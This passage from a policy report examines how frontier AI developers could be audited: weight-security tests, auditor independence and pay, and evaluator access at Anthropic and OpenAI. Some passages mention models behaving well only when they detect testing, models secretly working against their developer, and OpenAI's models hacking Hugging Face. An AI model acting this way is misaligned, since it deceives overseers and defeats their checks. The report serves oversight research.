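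| Evidence | Permissions exported while the auditor watches; 12 months of storage and network logs that storage administrators cannot edit; the approvals; the list of protected systems |
| Test | The auditor checks every account with permission and matches copies in the logs to approvals. Staff then try to copy a harmless dummy file without approval. The auditor also searches other company systems for stray copies. |
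| Pass rule | No unauthorised account has permission, and the total is within the limit. Every copy has two earlier approvals. Every attempt to copy the dummy file fails and triggers an alert within 15 minutes. The search finds no stray copies. Missing records count as a failure. |
| Exception rule | If an emergency threatens the weights, the head of security alone may approve a copy to a destination chosen in advance. A second approver reviews it within 24 hours, and the developer deletes it within 30 days. The developer may use this exception twice a year. |

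Suppose the logs show 312 copies leaving the protected systems in a year, few enough for the auditor to check them all instead of a sample. The auditor finds that 309 had two approvals before they were made. Two more were emergency copies, made when the cooling failed in a data centre, and they met every condition of the exception rule. The last copy has two approvals, but the second came an hour after the copy, so the developer fails.

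The pass rule is strict enough to fail one late signature in 312 because a rule that tolerated errors in 1% of copies would have allowed three copies with no approval at all, and a thief needs only one. The auditor can still report that the late approval was for a known destination, which is much less worrying than a copy nobody can explain.

The limit of 40 accounts is open to dispute. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company drastically cut the number of people authorised to access them, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. If a regulator can't justify one number for every company, the standard could require each developer to justify its own to the auditor, though this would give developers back some control over how strict the rule is.

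### Passing the test and losing the model

A developer could meet this requirement and still be vulnerable if the two approvers accepted each request within seconds, without reading it. An auditor could check for this by looking at how long approvals took, or by having someone submit an improper request to see whether anyone refused it.

Attackers can also use or imitate a model without copying its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release to selected organisations. The commentary describes access to the model, not theft of its weights, so the rule about copying would not have covered this incident. RAND's list also includes distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on a model's answers.

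RAND stresses that strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences against another, so the worked example includes a search for stray copies of the weights. If a researcher left a copy on a forgotten server two years ago, a thief could take it even if the approvals and logs for the protected systems were perfect.

The test may also be poor. Companies in the payment card industry use tools to scan their networks for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite independent research that found some of these tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security problems sometimes received certificates.

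One remedy is to have experts attack the system. RAND's SL4 includes automated and manual attempts to remove weights. An auditor could hire a team and give it four weeks to get the dummy file out. The developer has a problem if the team succeeds, but a failure shows only that this team couldn't do it in four weeks, while a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying.

### The box-ticking objection

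Critics argue that detailed standards make this problem worse. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may complete the required steps and assume they are secure, without developing a broader strategy. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also worry that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

The detail in a standard also goes out of date. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that static standards can do active harm. It notes that within about a year of launch, ChatGPT had moved to new underlying models and could work with images. A safety standard written for the original product would have missed much of what users could do with the later one.

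Anthropic reported another example in October 2026. It had been paying outsiders to find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then built an automated system that matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, taking one to two days instead of weeks or months. A standard written a year earlier might reasonably have required human testers, and companies could have kept paying for the weaker method to satisfy their auditors.

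Regulators can be slow to update their guidance. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found that the American government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants considered it irrelevant.

A law could make an outcome binding, such as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, and leave the methods open. That aim would remain sensible however the attacks changed, but an auditor would still have to examine the methods. RAND notes that most advanced attackers stay undetected for years, so the absence of a known theft doesn't show that nobody has stolen the weights. Without an agreed list of methods, the result will depend heavily on the auditor's own judgement.

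Legislators could also require a revision every year. This would have helped the chemical plants, but it wouldn't ensure that the revisions were improvements. Anthropic's five versions show that frequent revision alone doesn't make a standard stricter. Making old rules expire automatically would force somebody to act, but it could leave no rules at all. When the legal authority for the chemical programme lapsed in 2023, the agency responsible could no longer enforce it.

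Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent, independent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising how auditors examine AI. They cite accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines as fields where an independent body maintains the standards. The board would have auditors examine both how a company builds a model and the finished model, because an attacker can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the model. A developer might also have to predict a model's abilities before training, so that an auditor could check whether the trained model matched the prediction.

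Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them more authority than an industry code.

A board would face the same shortage of independent experts as the auditors. Manheim and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have captured standard-setting in other industries. The American electricity industry writes its own security standards, which the federal government approves and enforces. A review found that these standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation, so government approval is not enough if officials can't tell what the industry has left out.

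Combining the replies answers more of the objection than any one of them does. Legislators could name the attackers a developer must withstand, and a board could update the controls and tests. Developers could use a different control if they proved it worked just as well, as the payment card industry already allows.

### Who is writing the standards

Frontier AI has no such board yet, and several organisations are working on separate parts of the problem. In April 2026, NIST was still inviting outside views on priorities and "standard practices" for AI cybersecurity (*Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions*, 2026).

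The SL5 Task Force is drafting requirements for SL5, RAND's highest security level. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach this level. The first draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and buying special hardware, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

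METR (2025) wrote an example framework based partly on California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. This requirement prevents a company from relying on an old document, but an auditor would have to establish what the state of the art was on the day of the audit.

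The signatories of President Trump's accord are writing minimum standards for their own internal controls. California's forthcoming criteria for verification organisations will govern who may check developers, but will not set how well developers must protect their weights. Illinois auditors could use RAND's levels or NIST's controls to assess a developer's internal controls, but falling short of either would not break Illinois law.

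## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient. Lawmakers who want to remove that reason have to decide what kind of organisation carries out the audit, who selects it, who pays it and who checks its work.

### Government inspectors, private firms and nonprofits

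A government can send its own inspectors, license private firms or rely on nonprofits, which do much of the outside testing of frontier models today. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries and found many mixtures of public and private involvement. In aviation, public officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm.

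Frontier AI meets all four conditions, but Stein and colleagues would still divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most governance and security audits, because they already do this work in other industries. For example, a private firm would check whether two managers approved each copy of the model weights. The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work, so it is weak evidence that this division is the best one.

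Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, with a public body supervising them. They doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or adapt quickly enough. Competing auditors would have a reason to improve their methods, and the public would not depend on the competence of just one. No auditor would need every skill, because a lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or computer security and take responsibility for the whole audit. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win auditing contracts, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in who does the audits.

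Public inspectors can report a fault without losing a client. A law can let them enter a building and demand documents, whereas a private auditor usually has only the rights in its contract. The state also keeps what its inspectors learn, which helps it write better standards and respond to incidents. When inspecting the security of model weights, officials may have classified intelligence about how foreign hackers operate.

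The main obstacle is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies in the field, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

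Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

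Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The sample consisted of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

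- The researchers chose an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

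Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at factories under the reformed system.

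Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extreme readings widened this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% are capped. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution.

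The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Honest AI audits could have a similarly limited effect in Illinois, where a critical report does not itself lead to a penalty.

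The researchers introduced most of the reform as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the reformed system started receiving it at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no repeat visits, and auditors known to be lenient would still attract clients without random assignment.

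The reform did nothing about the roughly 30% of factories in each group that submitted no audit. It cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300.

An AI regulator could use the same kind of repeat visits for simple checks, such as checking that each copy of a model's weights was approved. A judgement about whether a model might deceive its overseers would be much harder to repeat, because two careful, competent teams could disagree.

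### Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX

Random assignment would not have removed every conflict of interest at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. If the auditors had challenged the accounts, their firm might have lost both. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditing strictly separate from consulting. A firm that designs a developer's system for protecting model weights should not then audit it.

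Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had for years relied on confirmations from a trustee instead of getting the balances directly from the bank that supposedly held the money. An AI auditor would be relying on similarly weak evidence if it accepted a spreadsheet of authorised accounts without watching someone export it from the system that grants access.

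Public supervision did not protect Wirecard's investors either. Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had questioned its accounts.

Employees on Boeing's payroll did much of the Federal Aviation Administration's certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded that the agency had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software. An AI inspectorate with too few experts could end up in the same position if it let a developer's own safety team perform the tests.

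Competition between auditors can make them more lenient. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If an analyst refused to give a package the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An honest agency would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for dishonesty was years away. The government had certified these agencies, and Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to face the same pressure.

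### Who checks the auditor's work

After Enron, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides which firms may audit companies listed on American stock markets. It also inspects audits and can fine the firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It could have a second team redo an audit with the same access, or test whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

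There is some evidence that such inspections help. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those in countries that let the PCAOB inspect with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refused inspection may have differed in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole gap.

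Two decades after its inspections began, the PCAOB still finds many poor audits. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the board chooses many risky audits to review.

Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The repeat visits in Gujarat would have been far less useful if auditors had known in advance which readings the colleges would check.

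### How many AI auditors there are

At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, at 15 to 20.

METR has grown quickly. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By November 2026, its website listed 25 technical staff, plus operations and policy teams. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

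These numbers are still small for annual audits of whole companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and that Apollo is supplying a team of six for four months. That would be about a third of Apollo's staff, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of its size. Teams of the same size at six developers would take 36 people, and Apollo's assignment covers only whether models might secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice.

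Conventional computer security has many more auditors. Firms that test networks and certify security controls already work for some leading developers, so an Illinois auditor could hire one to check access logs. Brundage and colleagues think the assessment of how well developers protect model weights is far less developed. They suggest training academics, including graduate students, to increase the number of auditors.

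### Few clients and close ties

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get nearly 17% from each, and would need a seventh to fall below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for companies outside the frontier. A large accounting firm would easily stay under the limit, but it might hope to sell the developer consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

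Having few auditors could have one advantage, since Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations. But they add that recent American experience suggests this incentive isn't enough without supervision.

Many of the experts also come from the companies they would audit. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR in 2022. Miles Brundage worked there for seven years before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. Former employees know where to look for problems, and both founders left to press for outside checks. But an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. Other auditors own shares in AI companies, and shares in unlisted companies can be hard to sell quickly.

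In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders.

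Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies grant this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. A legal right to audit would reduce this dependence but might not end it. A nonprofit that conducted the compulsory audit might still want voluntary access for its other research, and a developer could withhold it after a critical report.

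Developers may even influence who is on the audit team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that under OpenAI's November agreements, the company in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. A company may have good security reasons to vet someone who will see its secrets, but if it doesn't have to explain a refusal, it can also keep out the most sceptical auditor.

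### Who could pay instead

An auditor funded by donations doesn't depend on fees, but it can still have ties to the industry. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it relies on substantial free use of the companies' models. AVERI has accepted money from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Donors can change their priorities, so donations are a risky way to fund audits that the law requires every year.

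A levy on developers would be more reliable. Illinois legislators could add the auditors' fees to what large developers will already pay towards administering the law. If six developers equally shared a budget the size of the one for Britain's AI Security Institute, each would pay £11 million a year. Smaller companies would pay less if the levy were based on revenue. Developers could still lobby to keep the total low, but none could punish an auditor by withholding its fee.

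A flat fee instead tempts the auditor to do less work, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by using repeat visits and paying auditors for accuracy. AI auditors could earn a similar bonus for accurate counts of accounts and approvals, but not for judgements that nobody can yet check. Paying them for each fault they found would encourage long lists of trivial faults.

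Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers pay for audits, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But the policy limit caps its losses. An insurer with a $1 billion limit would lose no more from a catastrophe that caused $50 billion of damage than from an accident that caused $1 billion, so it would have little reason to pay for closer audits of the worst risks.

Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a payment model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC still described the funding of evaluators as an open question.

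### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence from elsewhere | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies shop for a lenient auditor | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | Few auditors are qualified and free of conflicts |
| Levy-funded pool | Auditors fear losing the client's fee | Part of the same package | Officials must set a fair fee without knowing what a good audit costs |
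| Rotation | Auditors grow too close to a client | Gujarat's three-year limit had not stopped false reports | A new auditor must learn a complex company from scratch |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors hope for a job with the client, or have just left one | KPMG misused inside knowledge from people it had hired | They exclude many of the few experts |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors enter the market | Certified auditors filed false reports in Gujarat | No settled standard exists for judging competence |
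| Liability | Careless audits cost the auditor little | FTX's accountants were fined only $745,000 | Large claims could ruin a small auditor |

Random assignment and a levy have the best evidence behind them, but that evidence covers them only as parts of one package. Assignment would also be less random in AI than in Gujarat. Suppose a state has accredited five auditors. One helped to design the developer's security, another has a lead auditor who worked for the developer until last year, and a third has no free staff. Only two are left to draw from. That is still better than letting the developer choose, because the developer can't reward either auditor for leniency.

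Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A regulator could assign an AI auditor for three years and forbid an immediate second term. The auditor would then have time to understand the developer's systems and no renewal to seek. Rotating auditors would achieve less if the developer still chose each replacement.

Cooling-off periods require a harder compromise, because a longer ban gives more protection but leaves fewer qualified auditors. California will bar some recent employees from auditing their former company for 12 months. Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. They would also forbid lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require other team members to disclose theirs.

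Accreditation is most useful if it can be revoked. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with separate qualifications in fields such as information security and biosecurity. The accrediting body should also examine how well auditors protect their own systems, since those systems will hold developers' secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

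Liability has to be large enough to discourage carelessness without driving auditors away. Scholl calls the fine on the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, insubstantial. But a court could also hold an AI auditor responsible for billions of dollars of damage after it earned a modest fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that this risk might lead auditors to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, with either the developer or the auditor always liable for harm within the audit's scope. Courts would struggle to apply such a rule until AI auditing has an established practice.

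## Opening confidential information to auditors

Even an independent, well-paid auditor needs the company's logs to check who copied a model's weights. An audited developer has to open files that rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to read, so it wants a say in which auditors read them, where, and what the auditors publish afterwards.

### Which records can test which claims

| Material | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
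|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model refuses to help with biological weapons | Whether it behaves differently outside a test |
| Model weights | The refusals would survive an attempt to remove them | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Training records | Nobody trained the model on the test questions | Whether the records are complete |
| Computing logs | Training took fewer than 10^26 operations | What the chips were working on |
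| Security architecture | Weights can leave the protected systems by only one route | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Board papers | Directors saw the test results before a release | Whether they understood them |
| Staff interviews | Nobody overruled the safety team to meet a deadline | Whether the people interviewed remember correctly and speak freely |

An auditor can use computing logs to check how much computation a training run used, which outsiders can only estimate. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the Illinois threshold, but the logs show 40,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^26. The developer would have to explain what the chips were doing besides the declared run.

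Auditors can also check records against one another. Board minutes might record that directors approved a release on 3 March after reviewing the final safety tests, while the testing system shows that the last test finished on 5 March.

The weights are the most valuable item in the table, but an auditor rarely needs them to judge security. An auditor checking that two managers approved every copy of the weights, for example, needs the permissions, the logs and the approvals.

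### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A tester with black-box access sends a model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds something customers don't get, such as the model's unedited reasoning, versions saved during training, or a version without safety filters. White-box access lets the tester study the weights and the calculations inside the model, and retrain it.

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help anyone make a nerve agent. A black-box tester asks 1,000 times and gets 1,000 refusals, but can't tell whether they came from the model or a separate filter. A grey-box tester switches off the filter and gets 30 useful answers. A white-box tester briefly retrains the model, as a thief could, and it then answers almost every time. The product may be safe for customers, but the model would be dangerous if stolen.

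Black-box testers are also the most likely to miss a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. The model's raw reasoning may reveal this, although newer models' reasoning does not always include it. Testers with white-box access can look for signs of it inside the model, but researchers may disagree about what those signs mean. Even full access to a model will not show whether managers ignored a bad result.

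Grey-box access has become more common among the largest developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

### How developers protect their secrets, and what it costs

A confidentiality agreement forbids the auditor from revealing what it learns. Such an agreement is cheap, but the threat of a lawsuit won't stop a spy, and it can keep an honest auditor from reporting problems. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says Reuters saw a contract under which a developer could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, it can suppress evidence of its own carelessness.

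Developers also keep audit teams small and screen their members. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This limits leaks, but those colleagues can't check how the team interprets its evidence.

A small team may also have too much to read. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

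Auditors can read confidential documents on site so that the documents stay in the developer's building. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. An escort may discourage employees from speaking frankly. A developer that owns the auditor's laptop could also see which files the auditor opens and infer what the auditor suspects.

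An auditor who isn't allowed to copy documents can be left without proof in a dispute. A digital fingerprint partly solves this problem. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor takes the fingerprint away and the developer keeps the file. A second auditor can then use the fingerprint to check that the file hasn't changed, as long as the developer still has it.

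White-box tests need stricter protection because the tester works with the model's weights. The developer can provide a room of computers with no outside connection, inspect the auditor's software before it enters the room and review the results before they leave. But the developer then learns how the auditor tests and could train its next model to pass. Other researchers also can't repeat the test unless the developer lets them into the room.

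An auditor can answer some questions without seeing the data. It can write a program that the developer inspects and runs on its own logs, and the developer then releases only the result. The result might be that 312 copies of the weights left the protected systems and that three of those copies did not have two prior approvals. A second auditor could repeat the check with the same program and logs, so the result is easier to reproduce than notes taken in a reading room.

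Such a program, however, checks only what its author thought to check. A person reading the log might notice that one manager had approved dozens of copies at three in the morning, while the program would count them as approved. The program would also accept a doctored log, so the auditor needs to take a fingerprint of the log when the system exports it. And the developer has to limit how many checks the auditor runs, because the results of many narrow checks can together reveal the records the developer meant to hide.

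### Could auditors leak the secrets they check?

Developers fear that auditors will leak their secrets to competitors or make them easier to steal. An auditor with several clients holds confidential information about competing developers, so one dishonest employee or one break-in could expose them all. An auditor with a few dozen staff also can't spend as much on security as a frontier developer.

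In one of the security incidents that METR (2026) reported, attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. They failed, but METR called it a near-miss.

One reply is that auditors can do most of their work while the things a thief wants most, the model weights and detailed security plans, stay on the developer's machines. Another is that developers already trust many employees and contractors, and six auditors add little to that number. However, an auditor who also works with competitors may pose a greater risk than an ordinary employee.

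Developers and evaluators have discussed two further safeguards, according to The Indian Express. Company employees could watch the auditors, and auditors could be barred from working at two developers at once. The second rule would cut an already small supply of experts. It would also prevent anyone from noticing, for example, that one company's test was much easier than its rival's.

None of these measures helps when the confidential information is itself the evidence about risk. METR encountered this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

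Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

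His argument is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is a poor basis for safety standards. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might seize control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to improve the methods. A compromise would be to give the unredacted report to a regulator, who could judge whether the redactions were justified without revealing the redacted details to the company's rivals.

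### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms.

The team consists of six METR employees. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

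Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when they matter enough. They could matter a great deal if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because the evaluators would need to know that before relying on the written reasoning.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

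Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR's is the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

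Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to preserve the partnership.

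### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the assessors' own accounts.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems; six people for four months | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
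| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | One training run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents; six weeks | No publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
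| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Tools for analysing model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Goodfire's task is closer to technical consulting than to an audit. Zvi Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its main safety commitments. An auditor under the Illinois law would have to check this.

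OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay makes sense while a security hole is still open, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Assessors can tell readers about important restrictions. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and lets Apollo explain how any other redactions affected its conclusions.

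The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

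Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team ignored monitoring alerts for a month. Apollo could look for the unanswered alerts in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it had no access to those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, it could report only that OpenAI had declined. The rule guards against rumours, but it makes events that left no written record the hardest to report, and those are the events an auditor most needs interviews to discover.

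OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies the devices but does not pay it. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will not learn of a serious fault found only in an internal model, but the committee will, because it will receive the unredacted findings.

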